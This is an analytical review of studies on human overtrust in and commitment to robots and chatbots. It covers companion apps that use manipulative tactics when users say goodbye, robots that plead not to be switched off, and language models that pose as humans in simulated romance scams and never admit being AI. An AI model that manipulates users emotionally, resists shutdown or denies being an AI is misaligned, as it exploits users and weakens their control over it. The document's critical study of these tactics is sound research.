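Psychologists have long known that people rely too much on automation, even when it looks nothing like a partner. They call it automation bias when people think a technology is more capable than it is, and complacency when they stop checking it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* relied too much on automation in this way. If such overreliance also explains the evacuation results, a robot's social behaviour should make little difference to how many people follow it.

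Holbrook and colleagues tested something similar in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot told them whether it agreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

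In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but after a disagreement, their final answers were right only 54% of the time. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, we can use these figures to estimate the two kinds of error described earlier. When the robot was wrong to disagree, people switched to its answer about 53% of the time, which is over-reliance. When it was right, they kept their own wrong answer about 28% of the time, which is under-reliance. So people had some idea of when to ignore the robot, but they would have done better to ignore it every time.

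It made no difference whether the robot was a life-size humanoid in the room or a projection of one. The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three virtual robots:

| Virtual robot | Answers changed after it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked and gestured | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera that talked | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

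The talking robots influenced people three or four percentage points more than the text box did, a small but statistically reliable difference. Most of the over-reliance here therefore can't have depended on a face, a body or conversation during the task. A joint-action response might account for the difference, although a talking machine may also just seem cleverer.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted the robot's competence and were not merely deferring to authority. This is plausible, but people gave these ratings afterwards, as with the ratings of FACE, so listening to the robot may have raised them.

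The participants were also less foolish than the results suggest. They never learned which answers were right, so they had no direct way to discover that the robot was guessing. They mostly deferred to the robot when they were unsure, and their average confidence in the answers they changed was 49 out of 100. It is sensible to seek a second opinion when unsure, but they were wrong to assume that the robot's opinion was worth having.

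Over-reliance can also affect people's decisions after they stop using the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment, with no robot or emergency, in which people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors as the AI after the help stopped.

Moral advice may be an exception. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, people often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and none of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. But people don't always describe their own reliance accurately. Wagner reports that the routes people took in his simulations often conflicted with what they said about their behaviour.

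### A test of joint action

Researchers would need to know what people do without a robot's guidance before they could tell whether joint action adds anything. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues include this baseline in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, which uses a virtual-reality simulation of a shooting. In one condition, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. In the others, it gives bad advice and finally tries to lead people towards a distant exit near the shooter. Beforehand, the robot tells everyone that they may use any exit and has them lead it out of a building by whichever one they like, so they have less reason to think the experiment requires them to follow it.

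UC Merced reports that in one of Holbrook's virtual-reality studies, more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. A comparison with people who weren't told to stay can show how much of the delay the robot's instructions caused. It can't show whether participants responded to the robot as a partner or just followed its instructions as they would those of a talking fire alarm.

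To test whether joint action leads to overtrust, an experiment should give all participants the same robot, with the same label and record of mistakes. Half of them could carry a table to the meeting room with the robot, while the other half watched it carry the table with an experimenter. Both groups would see equally good evidence of its skill, but only the first would have acted jointly with it. When the alarm sounded, the robot would stand still and point to either a usable exit or a dark room. If joint action leads to overtrust, more people in the first group should head for the dark room.

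A third group could carry the table with one robot and then take directions from another of the same model. If they followed the second robot just as readily, the shared work would have increased their confidence in robots generally rather than creating a bond with one robot.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the one in 2016. It would also need to avoid a situation in which nearly everyone follows the robot, because joint action could not then raise the share who follow much further. If half of the people who only watched went to the dark room, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with joint action.

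### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Social behaviour might even protect people from relying on a faulty robot, by making them react more strongly to its mistakes. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a 2026 experiment in which 50 men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". For the other half, it spoke the same lines but kept still.

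Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. In one task he chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

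The men engaged more with the expressive robot at first. Once the mistakes began, the robot's influence on their decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust in both versions dropped sharply. The loss of trust was linked to the men's later behavior only with the expressive robot. Activity also rose in brain regions people use to think about other minds, which the researchers interpret as a reaction to a broken social norm rather than a technical fault.

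These results do not show that expressiveness makes people safer. The link between trust and behaviour comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 men in each group, and finding a link in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The mistakes always came in the third session, so boredom after two hours in a laboratory may explain some of the lost influence. The robot's arguments had also stopped making sense, so ignoring it was reasonable, well-calibrated trust that didn't require the men to feel betrayed.

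The timing of the mistakes may explain why Pepper lost influence while people still followed the guide robot in the fire experiment. Pepper made its mistakes in the advice the men were judging, whereas the guide robot's were several minutes before the alarm. The Georgia Tech researchers could get people to disregard the guide robot only by having it make errors during the emergency.

Timing also affects how well a robot's apology or promise restores trust. In online simulations described on Wagner's slides, a robot that had taken people on a detour apologised ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") or promised to be a better guide next time. In one set of results, the measure of trust was 23% when the message came early and 70% when it came late, as people were deciding where to go. A designer could therefore use a well-timed apology to get people to follow a robot that navigates no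 better than before.

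## Companion apps and scam chatbots that use the bond

Ending a conversation is normally a small joint action, in which each person waits for the other to do their part. On the phone, one person says she had better get going, the other says "OK, speak soon", and both say goodbye before either hangs up. If the other person says "Oh, did I tell you about Mark?" instead, she can still hang up, but most people would find that rude.

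If people wait for a chatbot's agreement before closing an app, even though they don't need it, a company can keep them talking by having the chatbot withhold it. Scammers take longer, chatting with someone for weeks and asking for money only once they have become friends.

### Saying goodbye to software

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. They appeared in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and about 12% of 2,198 conversations with a GPT-4 companion from an earlier study of loneliness. Most conversations contained no farewell, so people don't seem to feel they must say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend.

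Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the longest they appeared more than half the time. The researchers conclude that more engaged people are more likely to say goodbye. That may be right, but they searched whole conversations, so longer ones had more chances to contain a farewell.

De Freitas explains in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that someone who says goodbye volunteers that she is about to leave. A company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to act on that information.

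To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers tested six popular ones. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative. The paper's abstract describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", although no human user was trying to leave.

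PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average for these five is 37%, the figure that most reports of the study quote. Flourish gave none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The researchers sorted the 374 manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
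| Claiming to suffer if the user goes | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Restraining the user | Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

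The most common tactic is also the most innocent, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" to someone who left after four messages. The researchers did not compare the apps with human conversations, so it is hard to know how much of the 37% goes beyond ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

The audit also can't show that the companies planned any of this. Character.ai's users, for instance, have created millions of characters, and a possessive boyfriend in a role-play might grab someone's arm without any instruction from the company. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the developers' instructions or from how they trained the models. Flourish is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, which suggests that commercial incentives matter. But Flourish is only one app, and Chai manipulated users far less often than Talkie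 although both carry advertising.

Intent is easier to infer when the appeal is part of the app's interface, because a language model can produce a clingy message by itself, but someone usually has to design a menu. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app, Cute AI, that shows users a plea not to leave the chat when it presents them with options.

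### What happened when the chatbot objected

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 3,458 US adults (3,300 in the abstract). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion that ran on GPT-4. They knew Jessie was an AI. When the time was up, the software prompted them to send one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. People could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

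The table shows how long they stayed and how many messages they sent after Jessie's reply. For the last three columns, the researchers read about 50 conversations per tactic in which the person had written back. A reply could count under more than one heading.

| Jessie's reply | Time | Messages | Polite | Curious | Hostile or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 s | 0.2 | – | – | – |
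| Hint of something more | 98 s | 3.6 | 22.4% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Restraint | 63 s | 1.6 | 43.5% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 s | 1.5 | 39.1% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Leaving too soon | 43 s | 1.0 | 55.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Claiming to suffer | 42 s | 0.9 | 54.2% | 2.1% | 20.8% |

All five tactics reliably increased both the time people stayed and the number of messages they sent. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is for messages sent after the hint ("I want to say one more thing"). The increase looks so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent hardly any messages. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average, compared with 26 to 47 seconds for the other tactics.

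Some of this may have nothing to do with manipulation. Jessie's plain goodbye completed the closing, whereas each of the five tactics left it unfinished, and people may have stayed because they were still waiting for a goodbye. The sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, would have been the best test of this, because it withholds the goodbye without adding a plea or a hook. The experiments left it out. (Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics kept people longer, but the researchers tested only five.)

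Participants also said goodbye because the software prompted them to, not because they had decided to leave, so the experiment can't show that Jessie kept people talking when they wanted to stop. But people who got a plain goodbye rarely carried on, which suggests that few were keen to keep talking.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

If people stayed because they felt they owed Jessie something, the experiment would be good evidence that companies can exploit a sense of commitment. To find out why they stayed, the researchers asked participants to rate how angry, curious and guilty they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable continuing seemed. They then tested which of these ratings could statistically account for the extra time and messages.

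Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the effects. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the hint. Anger was associated with more messages and more words under all five tactics, but not with more time, possibly because people stayed only long enough to tell Jessie off. One person, told that Jessie existed solely for them, replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". However, people rated their feelings after the conversation, so some may have called themselves curious because they had noticed themselves staying.

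The guilt result does not quite rule out a sense of commitment. People tend to feel guilty when they have let someone down, so a participant who felt she owed Jessie a proper goodbye, and gave it one, would have had nothing to feel guilty about.

The conversations contain some signs of this. Of the people who wrote back, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person kept reassuring Jessie in response to its pleas and ended with "You take care of yourself too". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back later: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

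This is the study's best evidence of felt obligation, but it is weak. Politeness may be a habit, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they felt they ought to reply. If commitment were the main reason people replied, the tactic that most clearly expressed reliance should have worked best, since people are supposed to feel more committed when a partner seems to depend on them. But that tactic, Jessie's claim to exist solely for the user and to need them, had the smallest effect on both time and messages.

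De Freitas has since proposed that companion chatbots appeal to people's instincts for attachment and caregiving, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. On this view, someone who comforts a needy chatbot may be looking after it rather than acting because they feel they owe it something. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't sentient but cared for it anyway. If this explanation is right, needy appeals should work well, but they didn't when people had known the chatbot for 15 minutes.

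The second experiment tested whether a longer conversation would make people more susceptible to the hint. The 1,160 participants talked to the chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes, and it answered their farewell with either a plain goodbye or the hint. The hint again kept people talking, and it worked equally well after both lengths. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57.

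So the hint doesn't seem to need a bond. The experiment provides less evidence about tactics that might need one, because it didn't test them and 15 minutes is little time to form a bond. Polly, the factory worker, felt much more committed to her smoking companion after three years than after three weeks. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may find "I need you" much harder to ignore than Jessie's acquaintances did.

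### What the tactics cost users and companies

The extra time alone is hard to count as a serious harm. Someone who said goodbye twice a day and stayed 82 seconds longer each time would lose about 17 hours a year, but would probably learn that the "one more thing" was seldom worth hearing. Earlier research by the same group found that AI companions make people less lonely, so an extra minute may even help some users. But most people who replied to Jessie repeated that they were leaving, and the tactics did not work by making the conversation more enjoyable. The researchers did not measure participants' wellbeing or test whether repeated exposure to these tactics affects it.

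In the third experiment, De Freitas and colleagues looked at the costs to companies. They had 1,137 people read the end of a conversation on an imaginary companion app, in which the AI answered a farewell either neutrally or with one of the five tactics. The table shows average ratings out of 100:

| The AI's reply | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
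|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Hint of something more | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Pressing for an answer | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Claiming to suffer | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

Restraint and claims of suffering did reliably worse than the neutral reply on all three measures. None of the participants had used the app, so their opinions may not predict what attached users would do. They also rated the company's legal liability at 58 out of 100 even when the AI had only said "Okay. That's all for now", which suggests they found the question hard to interpret.

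If the ratings are roughly right, a company has little commercial reason to give up the hint, which kept people longest and did no measurable damage to their opinion of the app. In Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics, or to "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that took the second option would drop the pleading but continue to use the hint.

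Karpas quotes De Freitas as saying that people are bad at recognizing the hint as manipulation. Readers in the third experiment did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were looking at a single exchange from the outside, where a tactic is easier to spot than in the middle of a conversation.

### Robots that ask to stay on

Jessie's pleas may have been weak partly because granting them took time. A robot that asks someone not to switch it off makes a similar appeal, but the person can usually grant it by doing nothing.

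Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, had 85 people spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions about their preferences. Nao joked and talked about itself with some people and stuck to the task with others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each person that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, Nao cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark.

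Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with only one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea took 10 seconds on average to try to do so, while those who heard no plea took about 5 seconds.

Their reasons sound more like felt obligation than anything in the Jessie experiments. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as fear of doing something wrong or wondering whether the robot would keep interacting with them.

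Friendly conversation did not reliably make people more willing to leave Nao on. It made them like the robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards. But people hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a robot that had been strictly businesslike suddenly begged to be left on. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people needed time to make sense of an outburst that clashed with their impression of the robot. Like the hint in the second Jessie experiment, earlier rapport seemed to add little. But only 14 people left the robot on, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

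The voice had only told people they could switch Nao off, so leaving it on broke no rule. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), by contrast, an experimenter told 106 people at the start to switch the robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end, the robot asked them not to, and 33% did as it asked. *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, a Hungarian thesis that describes what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the robot said it was afraid of the dark.

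Everyone in this experiment heard the plea, so it can't show how many would have left the robot on without one, although Horstmann's result suggests very few. Őrsi and colleagues expected people to be more receptive after working with the robot as an equal than after being in charge of it. Being in charge made people quicker to refuse and slower to agree, but whether they agreed depended mainly on how positively they already felt about robots. People who found the request uncomfortable were more likely to grant it, perhaps because saying yes ended the awkwardness.

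Neither experiment shows that the plea harmed anyone, since a robot left on overnight uses only a little electricity. People will also switch a robot off when more seems to be at stake for it. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, who told people that switching off a robot would erase its memory and personality. Everyone switched it off, though they hesitated almost three times as long if it had been intelligent and agreeable during a game.

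A machine's shutdown can seem sad even if the machine doesn't plead or look like a person. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned in as if to watch, then asked them to turn it off. Most students described the arm as dying when all its motors cut out at once, as they do in an ordinary shutdown, but most said it had gone to sleep when it slowly folded in on itself first. A designer who wanted people to feel free to leave could use the same kind of gradual shutdown to make leaving easier.

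### A week with two strangers

Unlike the people in these experiments, victims of romance-baiting scams don't know that they are dealing with a machine. The scammer strikes up a friendship or romance by text, keeps it going for weeks or months, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims.

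Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. In one division they mapped, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work, mostly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. None reported that a model ran the whole friendship. The main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked labour was still cheaper, an advantage that shrinks as models become cheaper to use.

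To test whether a model could do the job, the researchers recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a language model playing a human character. Both partners followed the same general plan to build a platonic friendship. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished. The researchers said the other ten dropped out for reasons unrelated to the study.

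At the end of the week, participants reported more trust in the model than in the human (*p* = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (*p* = 0.020). The differences in how dependable the partner seemed (*p* = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online communication (*p* = 0.085) were not statistically significant. From the *p*-value for overall trust, we can estimate a moderately large effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants.

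On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%, or about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many people complied with both requests, which they do not report. The usual test for paired choices gives *p* = 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the model, and *p* = 0.18 if none did. The apps and the reasons given for installing them also differed. The human suggested a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, which people may have found more useful.

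The result shows that a model can keep up a friendship for a week without most people realizing it is a model, and that it can compete with a moderately motivated human. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. Real scammers have far more practice, and many work under threat of violence, so the result doesn't show that a model would outdo them.

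The attention participants gave the model probably explains much of its success. They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, more than twice as many as they sent to the human, and described it as a good listener and "almost addictive". After talking to it so much more, they probably felt they knew it better and trusted it more. They may also have felt they owed something to what seemed like a friend who took an interest in them, but the study didn't measure this. Some may have installed the app because it seemed to be part of the study.

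The scam relies on a series of requests. Victims first make small investments that appear to pay off, and they can often withdraw the money. The scammers then press them to invest much more. Salespeople use a similar approach, the foot-in-the-door technique, when they ask for a small favour before a large one. A person who has agreed once may want to be consistent, or may feel that she and the other party are now doing something together. Each partner in Gressel's experiment had only one planned request, so the experiment can't show whether doing small favours for a chatbot makes people more likely to agree to larger ones. A study could test this by having the model ask half of the participants for something trivial in the middle of the week, such as choosing a name for a plant, then ask all of them to install the same app at the end.

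### Whether it helps to know

The participants in the Jessie experiments knew that they were talking to software, and all five tactics still worked. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing doesn't change how their brains respond. That second claim is too strong as a general rule, since belief clearly mattered in the snake game and in some of the key-pressing experiments. But it fits these tactics well, because someone can be curious about what a chatbot will say next without believing that anyone is there.

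Knowing that a companion is an AI doesn't prevent deeper attachments either. De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. When the company removed the app's erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with something like grief.

The romance-baiting study can't show how much its results depended on participants mistaking an AI for a person, because none of them received a warning. Telling them the truth would probably have mattered more than it did with Jessie, because they thought they were getting to know someone with a job, a family and hobbies. Afterwards one said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Zhou and colleagues also found that people tend to be less generous towards a partner they know is a machine, and doing a favour for a friend is a form of generosity.

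During the week, a few participants suspected that the model was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. One asked outright and accepted the explanation that her friend was typing between work projects. Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities once they know the answer. Hindsight bias can make the clues seem more obvious than they were, but it doesn't explain how people knew which partner to pick. They must have noticed real differences during the week without realizing what those differences meant. If so, a warning that one partner might be a machine could have been enough for them to identify it.

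A scammer won't warn targets that they are talking to an AI, and the models didn't either. The researchers instructed three leading models of the time to play a human, then asked each model five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. None ever disclosed that it was an AI. Three commercial content filters also failed to detect simulated romance-baiting conversations, because the early stages of the scam consist of friendly messages with nothing to block. The few conversations they flagged were false alarms over harmless remarks.

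Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the farewell research, reports that curiosity has a weaker effect on people who perceive a reply as manipulative. Most of the proposed US laws on chatbots would require reminders that the companion is software, but users already know this. Learning that "before you go" is a common way of keeping them in the app may help them more.

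## Designing for commitment, and limits on it

Companion apps and scammers exploit people's bonds with machines for profit. Some researchers want robots to create a similar bond because they think it would help people and robots work together. They point out that someone can trust a robot to do its part but still get bored and wander off. In *Feeling committed to a robot*, Powell and Michael therefore propose that roboticists also try to elicit a sense of commitment, which would motivate people more directly to do their own part.

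### How a robot could make people feel committed

Michael and Salice suggest six ways to do this. A robot could build a reputation for doing its part, express emotions, make eye contact, move predictably, divide the work so that each partner depends on the other, and give or expect help when plans change. Powell and Michael add some simpler methods. The robot could tell people that it is relying on them, thank them, offer to return the favour, or ask for a promise. It could also show effort, which seemed to keep people playing the snake game for longer. For example, it might move its arm along a path that makes its target obvious, even if another path would use less energy.

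Much of the evidence for these cues comes from interactions between people. *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI* (Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which children could play a game alone or cooperate with an adult. Five-year-olds cooperated more if the adult had given them a wide-eyed look with raised eyebrows than if the adult had only glanced at them. Six- and seven-year-olds also protested more when an adult who had given them that look failed to cooperate, as though the look had been a promise. A robot's look might not have this effect. Michael and Salice cite evidence that young children will follow the gaze of a faceless robot if it responds to what they do, but following a robot's gaze is very different from feeling bound to the robot.

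Powell and Michael also want robots to notice when someone's commitment is fading, perhaps from her gaze or tone of voice, and respond with stronger cues. This part of the proposal most needs limits, because a robot that kept adjusting its appeals until someone stayed could learn which ones worked on her, whether or not staying was good for her. The table-carrying robot described earlier also adapted to each person, but it gave way to people who seemed unlikely to change course.

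### The expected benefits

The first benefit Powell and Michael expect from commitment is patience with robots, which are often slow and make mistakes. People may think a robot has broken down when it is only recalibrating. However, in a study they cite, people thought a robot that could converse was more capable than one that couldn't, but after a failure they thought it was the less capable of the two. A robot that chats to win people's commitment may lose more of their respect when it gets stuck.

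Some of this impatience comes from not knowing what the robot is doing. A message such as "Recalibrating, 20 seconds left" might help without making anyone feel bound to wait.

Powell and Michael also hope that commitment will keep people alert when a machine works so well that they stop paying attention. They imagine a driver, Claire, who switches on advanced cruise control during a long motorway drive, takes her hands off the wheel and starts to daydream. If a child walked into the road, she might react too late. They suggest she would be more likely to stay alert if she felt committed to the task she shared with the car.

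There is little evidence for this benefit. The planned tests in *True grit?*, described earlier, did not show that a partner's effort made people concentrate harder. The cues might even make people less attentive. Michael and Salice distinguish feeling committed to a robot from feeling that the robot is committed to you, and they expect the second feeling to make people more willing to rely on robots. A car that seemed to be working hard for Claire could produce both feelings, so she might feel that she ought to watch the road but also that she had less need to.

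Physiotherapy is a more promising use. A patient with a broken leg may skip sessions when the exercises become difficult or tedious, and Powell and Michael think a sense of commitment to her doctor could help her persist. They hope a robot could inspire the same feeling. The snake-game experiments at least measured persistence, although playing a dull game for 90 seconds is very different from doing painful exercises for weeks.

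### The risk the designers name

Powell and Michael acknowledge that a sense of commitment to a robot could lead people to act against their own interests. They cite Wiltermuth's experiments with sow bugs and loud noise, the robot that asked people to throw books in the bin, and the fire evacuation at Georgia Tech. They call the risk a conjecture. That is fair, because these results have other possible explanations and none of the experiments measured commitment to a robot. But the evidence for the benefits is also thin. A designer who expects a sense of commitment to keep patients exercising should also expect it to keep people doing things they ought to stop.

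Michael and Salice suggested in 2016 that people might usefully take more risks in rescue operations, operating theatres and military settings if they felt that a robot was committed to them. Powell and Michael later warned that commitment to a robot could be especially dangerous in military and rescue work, where people might endanger themselves or others for its sake. Both could be right. If a firefighter follows a robot into a burning building, its navigation may determine whether she saves someone or dies, and making her feel more committed doesn't improve that navigation.

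### Whether a person can owe a machine anything

If the physiotherapy patient really owed the robot her effort, her sense of commitment would at least be accurate. Michael and Salice discuss the objection that robots cannot make commitments. A robot does whatever its program ranks highest, so it's hard to see how a promise could make it resist a tempting alternative. But this objection is about what robots can owe people. It doesn't rule out people owing things to robots, since people can owe things to babies, who owe them nothing.

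The philosopher Raul Hakli takes a more broadly sceptical view in a talk summarised in the Collective Intentionality Conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020). He argues that robots lack the kind of autonomy that would make them responsible for what they do. Strictly speaking, they therefore cannot take part in commitments or joint actions, although it may be useful to treat them as partners. (On the broader definition of joint action used here, they can take part.)

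A related argument is based on mutual recognition, which Belhassein and colleagues describe as people identifying and accepting each other as social agents. If obligations to a partner require mutual recognition and a robot is incapable of it, a patient who feels she owes the robot ten more leg raises is mistaken.

However, recognition may not require that much. In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) offer what they call a deflationary account of recognition and discuss how it shows in behaviour. A robot that looks up when the patient arrives and adjusts to her pace might recognise her in some such sense. This could make the exercises go more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why she would owe the robot anything.

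Víctor Fernández Castro and Elisabeth Pacherie emphasise that commitments create obligations and entitle partners to make demands of each other. This adds to Michael and Pacherie's functional view, on which commitments are useful because they make partners more predictable. You may expect a friend to order a beer because she always does, but you won't blame her if she orders something else. If you expect a friend to give up his seat to an older person, you may feel entitled to reproach him when he doesn't.

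With two roboticists, they treat these views as complementary and apply both to a robot museum guide. If a visitor stops following, the robot could stop, look back and wait, then approach him and ask whether everything is all right. Fernandez Castro and colleagues write that this would make him aware of his obligations to the robot. The example assumes he has such obligations, but if he has only stopped to look at a rocket, it is hard to see how he has wronged the robot.

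Fernandez-Castro and Pacherie argue in *Joint actions, commitments and the need to belong* that people keep commitments mainly because they need to form and preserve lasting bonds. Belhassein and colleagues describe this as a need for frequent, pleasant contact with people, in relationships where each person has a lasting concern for the other's welfare. If this is right, a machine that has no such concern may trigger the need without being able to satisfy it, and lonely people may be the easiest to bind to a machine.

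In *Robot rights in joint action*, Löhr (2022) replies to the sceptics. People who do things together constantly claim small rights against each other. For example, if someone walks too fast, his companion can ask him to slow down, and if he puts too much salt in a soup they are making, he owes her an apology. Löhr argues that this kind of talk helps people cooperate. They can criticise a partner to make clear what they need in order to continue, and use praise to encourage them.

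He then imagines that the companion has no conscious experience but behaves exactly as before. He thinks she would still be entitled to ask the man to slow down, and sees no reason to deny that entitlement to a robot that behaved the same way. Such a robot would need to judge whether criticism was justified, state its own conditions for cooperating, and refuse to continue if its partner did not meet them.

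Löhr expected robots like this in the near future, and GPT-5.2 already did some of these things when it stated its terms in the cooperation games. But people may not owe such a machine anything, even if it is useful to talk as though they do. A person who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it, as when Jennifer tells Susie not to bother picking up the children. A rehabilitation robot could tell a patient that she may stop early, but the clinic or the manufacturer decides when it says this. That suggests that if the patient owes anyone her effort, she owes it to the clinic or the manufacturer.

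Löhr could rightly reply that we can owe an employee an apology even though she also follows her company's rules. But an employee has a life outside her job, and she loses something when we waste her time. Unless the same is true of a machine, a feeling of obligation to it is probably misplaced, though the feeling may still be useful as long as it helps the person who has it.

### A test for acceptable designs

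Under one possible rule, designers could elicit a sense of commitment only if it served a goal the user had chosen, the user would still accept it after learning how it worked, and the user could turn it off. Each of these conditions is harder to apply than it seems.

A patient may want both to walk again and to stop exercising after five minutes. The robot can't serve both wishes, so the designer has to decide which one it should serve. It seems reasonable to favour the goal she chose when she was rested and had time to think, unless she has since changed her mind.

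Disclosure matters because it lets her object. A technique does not pass the test just because it still works once she knows about it. Jessie's hint worked on people who knew they were talking to an AI, but that is not evidence that they would have agreed to the hint.

A robot that makes someone feel committed may also make her reluctant to switch it off, as Nao's plea to be left on did with some people. She can choose more freely if the robot isn't there when she decides and if she can still use the rest of the service after switching it off.

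A rehabilitation robot could meet all three conditions. Before the first session, a physiotherapist could explain to the patient that the robot will say it is counting on her, since hearing this may help her finish her exercises. The patient could instead choose a version that only counts repetitions, and she and the physiotherapist could review the choice every week without the robot in the room. She could stop a session whenever she liked, and the robot would not plead with her.

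Even then, the robot should stop its appeals if she reports sharp pain, because carrying on could injure her. Once she has recovered, it should also stop encouraging her to come, even if the clinic earns money from each visit.

Powell and Michael imagine a shop robot that goes to fetch a sweater for Jack from a shelf he can't reach. Someone has moved the sweaters, so the robot has to search for them. Jack can see where they are and thinks about going to a shop with human assistants. Powell and Michael suggest that if the robot had made him feel committed, he might have stayed, which would have limited the damage to the shop's reputation.

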